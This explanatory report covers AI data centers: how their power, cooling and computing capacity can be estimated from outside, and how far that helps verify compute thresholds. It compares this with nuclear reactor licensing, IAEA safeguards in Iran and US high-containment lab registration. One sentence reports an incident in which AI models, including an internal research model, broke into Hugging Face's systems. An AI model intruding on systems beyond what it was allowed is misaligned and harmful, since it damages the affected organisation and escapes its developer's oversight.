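# Physical signatures of AI data centers and what they reveal for oversight

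## What an AI data center is and what an overseer would want to know

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of computers with chips specialized for artificial intelligence. The chips include graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, and custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies use these sites to experiment on AI models, train them and run them for customers. The research organization Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them.

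The largest AI data centers can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and they need land, cooling equipment and power lines to match. Some proposals for overseeing AI development rely on this physical size, which software lacks, because an outsider who cannot see a computation may still be able to see the building where it happens. How much the outsider can learn from the building depends on what happens inside it.

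### From the substation to the chip, and out again

A large site usually takes its electricity from the high-voltage grid through a substation, a yard of transformers and switches on or near the campus. Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines. Electricity that a site generates for itself, on its own side of the grid's meter, is called behind-the-meter power. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, planned to start on gas and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of them.

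A data center lowers the voltage of its incoming electricity in steps, and each step wastes some energy. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives typical losses along the route. Distribution around the site loses 2 to 3 percent. The uninterruptible power supply, a battery-backed converter that keeps the computers running through short interruptions, loses another 2 to 4 percent. The power supply in each rack loses 4 to 6 percent, and the regulators on the circuit boards, which supply the fraction of a volt that a chip needs, lose 8 to 12 percent. Compounded, these losses amount to between 15 and 23 percent of the electricity sent toward the chips.

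An AI data center differs most from an ordinary one in its racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over 2 meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a conventional data center commonly uses about 10. Mughees and colleagues report that the newer Vera Rubin version uses between 190 and 230 kilowatts.

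Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and air cannot remove it fast enough at such densities, so data centers cool the chips with liquid. A coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, absorbs heat, and transfers it outside the rack to a separate stream of water, which carries it to equipment that releases it outdoors. One common arrangement uses a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, to move the heat into a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower and partly evaporates there. Another uses an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over its coils and so consumes much less water. Both arrangements require large machines with fans outdoors, on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can count these machines in satellite images and use the count to estimate how much computing equipment the building could hold.

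### Training, inference and units of size

The computers do two main kinds of work. A **training run** is the computation that produces or updates an AI model by adjusting it to fit patterns in very large amounts of data. **Inference** is running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent training runs for the most advanced language models used around 10^26 operations, and that a single chatbot response uses somewhat more than 10^14. By those rough figures, one training run uses as much computation as about a trillion responses. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand responses for each of them would add up to the same amount, so a busy site may be doing either kind of work.

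For the size of a site there are three terms to keep apart. **IT power** is the electrical power used by the computing equipment alone: the servers, plus the switches and other machines that connect and manage them. **Facility power** adds cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead. **Peak PUE** (from "power usage effectiveness") is the ratio between the two at full capacity:

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

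Ordinary PUE, which companies publish more often, compares energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be slightly lower than peak PUE, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about the site.

Take an imaginary data center with 100,000 chips, each drawing 1 kilowatt. The chips alone need 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates, from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, that complete servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, and that all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. So:

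- chips: 100 MW
- servers: 100 × 1.53 = 153 MW
- IT power: 153 × 1.14 ≈ 174 MW
- facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 174 × 1.4 ≈ 244 MW

Only about 41 percent of the facility's power goes to the chips. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the same chips would need a 209 MW facility, so two sites with identical computers can differ by 35 MW of capacity at the substation. Readers can make an even larger mistake when a press release gives a "data center's power" without specifying which power. All of these figures are capacities. Actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because some equipment is idle or down for maintenance.

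Chips differ in how much computing they do with the same amount of power, so analysts measure sites in **H100-equivalents** as well as in power. One H100-equivalent is the maximum computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, at 8-bit precision (a compact number format that developers often use in training).

### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, first among operating sites as of November 6, 2026. The table lists the four largest by IT power, along with Epoch AI's November estimates of their computing capacity. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

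| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks first in power but third in computing, probably because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, which perform fewer 8-bit operations per watt than the Nvidia GPUs that SpaceXAI and Microsoft mostly use. The computing figures are less reliable than the power figures. For most sites, Epoch AI does not know which chips are installed and infers them from what the company was buying at the time. Any error in the power estimate also carries over into the computing estimate.

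The 96 sites in the database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for IT power has doubled about every ten months. If both trends hold, the record-holding site will do about 40 percent more computing per megawatt each year, so a fixed size limit in megawatts would correspond to more computation each year. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest now planned, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028.

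### Why start before release, and why start with the building

An AI model can do damage before a company puts it on the market, when a law that applies only to marketed models would not yet cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own technical report found that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Prompted by the incident, Andrš (2026) asks in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a company never releases, and thinks it may. Andrš thinks the question matters most if AI systems begin to build their own successors, since much of that work would happen in-house.

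Lawmakers can impose duties earlier, at training, and have used the amount of training compute to decide who bears them. Such a cut-off is called a **compute threshold**. As of early December 2026, two are in force for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26, according to the law firm Steptoe. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that New York's RAISE Act, which also has a threshold of 10^26, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

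Both of the laws in force apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. A developer can know this before training starts because companies allocate computing resources to large runs well in advance, according to Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land. The California law covers developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But developers count the operations themselves. Outsiders have no direct way to measure them, and a company that undercounted or didn't report would leave no obvious sign.

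Buildings look more promising for oversight than computations do. A gigawatt campus stays where it is, while a computation can stop, restart elsewhere or split into pieces, leaving only files. Epoch AI estimates that a campus costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and it needs permits from local authorities before it can open. Thousands of people from many firms work on its construction; Abilene had around 3,000 on site in July 2025. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, which gives an authority time to ask questions. Smaller sites can go up much faster; SpaceXAI, then called xAI, brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Governments already control some nuclear and biological research partly through the buildings that house it.

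The idea's weakness is that a building is an imprecise proxy for a training run. Many of the largest sites serve customers as well as developers, so a rule covering every big data center would burden companies that never train an advanced model, and it could miss some that do. A developer can link several sites by fiber-optic cable and spread one run across them, and Ostrovsky expects companies to do so if training outgrows what a single site can supply. Epoch AI guessed in its earlier explainer that most training would stay at one site for about two more years, but it was far from certain. Whether it makes sense to regulate the building depends largely on how much inspectors can learn about the work inside, on site or from satellite images.

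### Five questions about a site

Suppose a **verifier**, an outside party that checks what a site's **operator** reports, wants to know whether somebody has trained a model above a legal threshold. The verifier needs to answer five questions, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest. Later sections examine how well each source of evidence, from building permits to power meters, helps answer them.

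1. **Does the site exist?** If the operator has declared it, meaning reported it to the verifier, the answer is trivial. Otherwise someone has to find it. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval running from 30 to 79 percent. Secrecy need not explain the rest. The database mostly leaves out sites below about 100 MW and those that opened before 2024, and its coverage outside the United States is thinner.

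2. **How large is it?** Here outsiders do fairly well. About 80 percent of the time, Epoch AI reckons, its estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that means somewhere between 740 and 1,450 MW, which is good enough to tell a giant from a medium-sized site and not good enough to check an operator's declaration closely.

3. **Who uses it?** The owner's name is often on a permit. The user may be a different company that rents the computers under a private contract, and there may be more than one. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the software company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and lists no user at all for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest operating site by power. Even where the names are known, the shares often are not.

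4. **What kind of work is it doing?** The same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' requests in the afternoon, and nothing about the building changes in between. The flow of electricity may, since training tends to hold thousands of chips near full power with sudden dips, while inference rises and falls with the habits of users. To see this a verifier needs measurements of the power as it varies, which a photograph of the cooling equipment cannot supply.

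5. **How much computation went into a given model?** The compute thresholds depend on this number. To work it out a verifier would have to know how many chips worked on the model, for how long and how efficiently, at every site that took part. Knowing that a site did nothing but develop new models would still not settle it, because companies use most of their development compute on experiments and on models that they never release. In the estimates that Ostrovsky cites for OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs account for less than a quarter of what each company spent on computing for research and development.

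## How nuclear facilities are licensed, sited and inspected

A company that wants to build and run a nuclear reactor in the United States needs approval for both construction and operation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. Officials therefore know where a reactor will stand, how large it will be and who will run it years before it produces any power. The overseer of an AI data center may have to work all of this out by observing the facility from outside.

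The NRC regulates safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing theft and sabotage) at American plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections and accounting are called **safeguards**.

### Permission to build and permission to run

Until 2026, US power reactors could be licensed under either of two parts of the federal code. Part 50 has a two-step licensing process and Part 52 has a one-step process, as the law firm Orrick explains in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

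Under Part 50, a company first needs a construction permit, which it can get before finishing the design. It must describe the main safety features, show that the remaining details can reasonably wait, and propose research to settle any open safety questions. It must also give the NRC "reasonable assurance," the usual standard of proof in this field, that the plant can run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public.

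When the plant is nearly complete, the company applies for an operating license by submitting the final design and safety analysis. The NRC must find that the company has substantially built what the permit allowed, that it can run the plant without endangering the public, and that it has the necessary skills, finances and insurance. This is risky for investors, because the NRC decides on the operating license after they have spent most of the money. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on it and agreed in 1989 to close it before it had sold any power commercially. The county had refused to take part in evacuation planning.

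The NRC created Part 52 in the same year, partly so that the hard decisions would be made earlier. A **combined license** permits construction and, with conditions, operation. The applicant has to settle nearly the whole design and make nearly the whole safety case before construction starts. The license lists inspections, tests and analyses, with criteria for passing each one, and the company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met them all. This one-step route therefore still ends with a review, but a narrower one that checks whether the finished plant matches the approved design. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first reactor to complete the process, got its license in February 2012 and the NRC's final finding in August 2022.

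The applicant has to prove its case at every stage of licensing, and the NRC can refuse a license without showing that the reactor would be dangerous. Neighbors and other affected parties can ask for a hearing, but they must first raise a specific, supported dispute. The burden of proof is then on the applicant. The applicant also pays for the reviewers' time by the hour. Once a plant is licensed, the burden shifts partly to NRC staff, who have to justify any change they want to order. If the plant is already adequately safe, they generally have to show that the extra safety is substantial and worth the cost.

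Both older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, assume a large reactor cooled by ordinary water. One rule, for example, caps the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200°F during an accident, but a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit other designs. The result, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 is optional, and the older routes remain in place, according to another law firm, Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants under Part 53 still have to show that the plant will be safe, mainly by analyzing what could go wrong with their design, how likely it is and what it would do to people nearby.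 They have more freedom in choosing the equipment that keeps the risk down.

### Choosing the site

The applicant must also prove that the site meets the criteria in Part 100 of the code. eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria*, part of the government's online edition of the code, requires every site to have two zones around the reactor. The reactor's owner must have the authority to control all activity in the inner zone, the **exclusion area**, and to remove anyone from it. People may live in the surrounding **low population zone**, but few enough that the authorities could protect them in a serious accident, for instance by evacuating them. The nearest center of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the low population zone's outer edge. If that zone ends 3 miles from the reactor, the population center must be at least 4 miles away.

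The applicant sizes the zones by assuming an accident in which the core releases radioactive material, then calculating the dose that a person nearby would receive. Under the original 1962 rule, someone standing at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid. The same maximum doses apply to someone who stays at the outer edge of the low population zone while the radioactive cloud passes. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, so 25 rem is roughly 40 years' worth. According to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (2012), these are reference values for judging sites, not acceptable doses for the public in an emergency.

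The figures look more precise than the knowledge they were based on. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, called its rule an "interim guide" because there was too little experience with reactors to write detailed standards. But the zones have lasted more than sixty years, and the eCFR text of Part 53 keeps them.

Applicants must also assess hazards from earthquakes, floods and weather, and from nearby industry, transport routes and military bases. They must identify any features of the site that would make emergency planning difficult. The NRC prefers thinly populated areas, but it can accept other sites away from very dense population centers after weighing safety, environmental and economic factors.

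### Resident inspectors and research reactors

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants full time, normally at least two per site. The owner must give them an office and the same access as regular employees, and nobody at the plant may announce that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. These resident inspectors read the control room's logs, walk through the plant and watch tests and repairs, while visiting specialists inspect areas such as fire protection and security. The NRC moves residents to another site after some years so that they do not become too attached to one plant.

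Even inspectors who are there every day see only a sample of what happens at a plant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors were on site.

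A research reactor license is the closest thing in this system to a license for research. The United States has about 30 research reactors, mostly at universities, and the largest produces 20 MW of heat, compared with more than 3,000 MW for a typical power reactor. Scientists use them to study materials, produce isotopes and train students. They need the same two approvals under Part 50, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allow, to permit "widespread and diverse research and development." In September 2024, Abilene Christian University, in the same Texas city as the Stargate campus, received a construction permit for a small molten-salt research reactor. The university needs a separate operating license to run it.

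The license for such a reactor sets limits on the machine and on what an experiment may do to it, such as how sharply the experiment may change the rate of the nuclear reaction. A committee at the site reviews new experiments. The operator can run an experiment without asking the NRC if it stays within the license and adds no more than minimal risk. A reactor that produces more than 10 MW of heat, or in some cases more than 1 MW, is legally a "testing reactor" and is subject to the siting rules in the NRC's *Part 100—Reactor Site Criteria*. Regulators control how much harm the equipment could do and mostly leave the choice of research to the scientists. This works because a reactor's power fairly reliably limits the damage a bad experiment can do.

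### The push for faster licenses

The United States is now trying to license reactors faster, partly to supply data centers. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, names artificial intelligence among the industries that new reactors should power. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years once its owner restarts it. The reactor's 835 MW would cover about four-fifths of the IT power at the New Carlisle data center.

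The order directs the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It requires the agency to finish by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Alongside Part 53, the NRC issued a rule in March 2026 that streamlines environmental reviews, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants reuse design approvals and tests from the Departments of Energy and War, Hogan Lovells reports. A separate order from May 2025 created a way for companies to build test reactors outside the national laboratories with the Energy Department's authorization instead of an NRC license.

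Supporters have good reason to complain about long, expensive reviews. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, said that it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work getting NRC approval for its first design, and that the approval did not by itself allow anyone to build a plant. Long reviews also harm public health if the electricity comes from coal in the meantime. The NRC expects Part 53 to cut duplicated reviews, let developers complete licensing in stages, and reduce the time and cost of bringing new reactors online.

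Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the executive orders would weaken safety oversight. A month after signing them, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason. If the NRC reuses another department's approval, it may also no longer look for flaws that the first reviewers missed. It is also unclear how much time faster licensing would save. The two new reactors at Vogtle received their licenses in 2012 but came online about seven years late, at more than twice the original budget, because of engineering and construction problems. But for a company with an untried design, the review may well decide whether investors wait.

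### Accounting for nuclear material

Safeguards start with a facility's design. Under the original rule, a government normally had to send the IAEA the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires the first design information as soon as the government decides to build or authorize the facility, and fuller details as the project advances. Inspectors then compare the documents with the actual building, which is called design information verification. They can repeat this check throughout the plant's life, since a new pipe or a hidden room might provide a way to remove material.

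Next comes **material accounting**. The operator keeps a record of how much uranium or plutonium enters and leaves, and the government passes the records to the IAEA. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories. At the end of each period, they check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

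Even without theft, a facility's records never exactly match the amount of nuclear material measured there, because measurements are imperfect. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. The IAEA uses a unit called the **significant quantity**, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

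At a large plant, accounting alone falls well short of that goal. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the standard error of the yearly balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. Inspectors might accept a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that they would wrongly flag an honest operator one year in twenty. If the errors follow a normal distribution:

- alarm level: 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kg
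- loss that would trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time: 2 × 132 ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Balancing the material accounts more often helps against a sudden theft, but less against a slow one. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, according to a safeguards tutorial from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. A camera may monitor a pool of used fuel, and a seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge," and if it is interrupted, someone has to measure the material again.

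All of this concerns material that the government has declared. After inspectors found a secret weapons program in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA drew up the **Additional Protocol**, which governments can accept in addition to their basic agreement. Governments that accept it must also declare some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and other activities. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to laboratories, which can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. According to the IAEA, samples from such visits in 2019 and 2020 contained man-made uranium particles from three places in Iran that the government had never declared.

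Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2023 it bought 1,768 images and carried out slightly more verifications (3,136). According to the IAEA, those verifications took 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days each.

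IAEA coverage has gaps. In 2023, 21 states still had an early form of agreement, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that exempts them from most reporting and verification. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about these states.

Still, the material itself makes nuclear inspection much easier. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and there are few ways to obtain them. Removing 25 kg from a store leaves a 25 kg shortfall that inspectors can look for. Enrichment and time in a reactor change the mix of isotopes, so a sample carries traces of its history, and dust can reveal past nuclear work in a room that has since been emptied. Computation leaves no comparable residue. Inspection is weakest against undeclared plants, especially enrichment plants, which can be small and use little electricity.

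### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, the IAEA knew a good deal about Iran's uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

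Monitoring already had large gaps elsewhere. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021. From then on, inspectors could not visit the workshops that make centrifuges, so the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States followed on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. They later returned to the undamaged facilities, and by late February 2026 they had visited every one except a power plant in early construction. Iran did not let them into any of the bombed facilities. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked again, and verification stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power plant in early June.

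In satellite images from these months, the IAEA saw damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor and severe damage at a heavy water plant. It also saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were there to repair the tunnels or remove the uranium, and it asked for access to inspect, without success. It wrote that without access it also could not confirm the "nature and purpose" of the activity at Natanz and Fordow, another enrichment site. By June 2026 it did not know the stockpile's current size, composition or location. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that studies Iran's program, criticized the agency's report for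 not discussing other sites where the uranium might be entombed, including Fordow and two tunnel sites at or near Natanz.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. If Iran had been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have given the agency design information when it decided to build the plant, and the agency would probably have known the location long before the war.

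An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 seemed to promise the return of inspectors. Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the accord required access, two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it. As of November, the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle remained. Iran answered that what inspectors learned would reach the American government, which sits on the agency's board, and could guide further attacks. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reports that on November 29 the nuclear chief ruled out inspections of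 sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes.

Grossi told reporters in June that if inspectors get in, they will first check whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing. They can weigh any uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg on record. If they find less, weighing will not show whether the rest is under the rubble or somewhere else.

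## How high-containment laboratories are licensed, sited and inspected

Inspectors can look for missing uranium by weighing what is left, but this doesn't work for bacteria and viruses because they multiply. A thief could take a trace of anthrax bacteria from a vial and grow kilograms elsewhere, and weighing the vial would not reveal the theft. Governments that want to control dangerous biology therefore concentrate on laboratories and the people who work in them.

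The US federal government decides who may hold certain pathogens and which experiments it will fund, but it does not license biological laboratories in general. As a result, two laboratories with the same equipment and equally dangerous microbes may face very different rules.

### Biosafety levels 3 and 4

Laboratories work at one of four **biosafety levels**, BSL-1 to BSL-4, and "high-containment" usually refers to the top two. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or deadly disease when people breathe them in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The bacteria that cause tuberculosis are an example. BSL-4 is for exotic microbes, such as Marburg virus, that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment.

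People enter a BSL-3 laboratory through two self-closing doors in a row. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than in the corridor, so air leaks in rather than out, and the exhaust goes outdoors instead of back into the building. Staff open cultures only inside filtered, ventilated cabinets, and every surface is sealed so that they can disinfect the whole room. Some BSL-3 laboratories also filter their exhaust and sterilize their wastewater, depending on what they study.

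A BSL-4 laboratory always does both. Its entrance is an airlock whose doors cannot open at the same time. Scientists either wear a full-body suit with its own air supply or reach through gloves into a sealed cabinet. On the way out, those in suits stand under a chemical shower, then undress and take an ordinary one. All the liquid waste, including the shower water, goes into tanks where heat or chemicals kill anything alive before it reaches the sewer. The exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency (HEPA) filters, each of which stops at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across, about the hardest size to catch. If the filters work independently, the share of these particles that gets through both is:

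0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million

A torn filter or a bad seal would ruin this figure, so laboratories test the filters regularly.

These features come from an advisory manual by two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some federal grants require recipients to follow it, but each institution chooses the biosafety level for its own projects. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no national standards for designing, building or running high-containment laboratories.

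### Registering to hold a select agent

The closest equivalent to a federal license is registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Congress ordered its present form in 2002, after anthrax spores mailed to politicians and journalists killed five people. A **select agent** is a pathogen or toxin on the program's list, which had 68 entries in August 2024. The list includes Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the poison ricin, and foot-and-mouth disease virus, which threatens cattle. Title 42, Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules for agents that threaten people, and two parallel parts cover those that threaten animals and plants.

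An organization that wants to hold a select agent first submits an application listing the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It also writes security, biosafety and emergency plans, and appoints a Responsible Official who is accountable for compliance.

The FBI then searches its records on each person. The law bars people with certain criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, among others. Clearance lasts three years. The search can find a conviction but not a scientist's intentions. The FBI concluded that the 2001 letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher with authorized access to the bacteria. Ivins died before a trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

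Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which covers only the agents, rooms and work described in it. Under the rule in the eCFR, the organization may not change any of these without approval. It also needs permission to ship an agent or to do certain experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. The program reviews the registration about every three years, and inspectors may come unannounced between reviews.

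An organization that breaks the rules usually gets 30 days to fix the problem, or longer if it agrees to a supervised plan. If there is a danger to health or security, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend the registration. A suspension can be limited to one agent, one scientist's work or one room, according to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. For the worst or repeated failures, the program can revoke the registration, and other agencies can impose fines or bring criminal charges.

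The annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program for 2024, published in September 2025, gives a sense of scale:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 230 |
| of these, approved for BSL-3 work | 181 |
| of these, approved for BSL-4 work | 8 |
| People with access | 8,902 |
| People refused access during the year | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

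The small number of violations may well mean that most laboratories comply, as the program believes, but inspectors who were too lenient would also report few violations. In 2025, inspectors found two violations serious enough to require urgent action, according to the program's later summary of inspection reports. A six-week government shutdown that fall limited the program's work and delayed 19 reports.

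The 2024 report also shows that stock-keeping works poorly for microbes. Laboratories reported nine losses. Eight were errors in the records, such as failing to note that a sample had been used up or destroyed. The ninth laboratory found its missing material. A real theft could look like a clerical error, and a thief who took only part of a sample might leave no gap in the records.

Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a term that includes needlesticks and spills that exposed only a worker. Nobody fell ill, but 945 people received medical attention as a precaution, and 876 of them worked at unregistered organizations. These include hospital laboratories, where staff may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before they know what is in it.

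### Laboratories that need no federal license

Neither the tuberculosis bacterium nor the MERS virus, which has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it, is on the select agent list. A private company could build a BSL-3 laboratory and study either one with its own money without a federal license for the laboratory. It would have to follow general laws on workplace safety, waste and shipping, and it would need a permit to import the virus, but no federal office would have to approve the laboratory or know it existed.

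Apart from the select agent rules, federal oversight depends mostly on federal funding. NIH's rules on genetic engineering apply to an entire university if NIH pays for any such research there, but not to a company that takes no grants. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. It is unclear how much of that research is dangerous, partly because nobody has to report it.

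GAO has criticized the oversight of high-containment laboratories since at least 2007, when it found that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, counting at least one still in planning, and that much less was known about laboratories outside the select agent program. Two years later it counted 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC but found no agency responsible for safety in all high-containment laboratories, according to The Scientist. The growth followed no overall plan; several agencies had each paid for the laboratories they thought they needed, according to GAO's 2009 report. In 2014 GAO called the oversight fragmented and "self-policing," according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

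A related weakness of the select agent program is that its two parent agencies own laboratories it regulates. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the program did not fully meet the standards for effective oversight, including independence. GAO also testified that in November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had mistakenly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training center.

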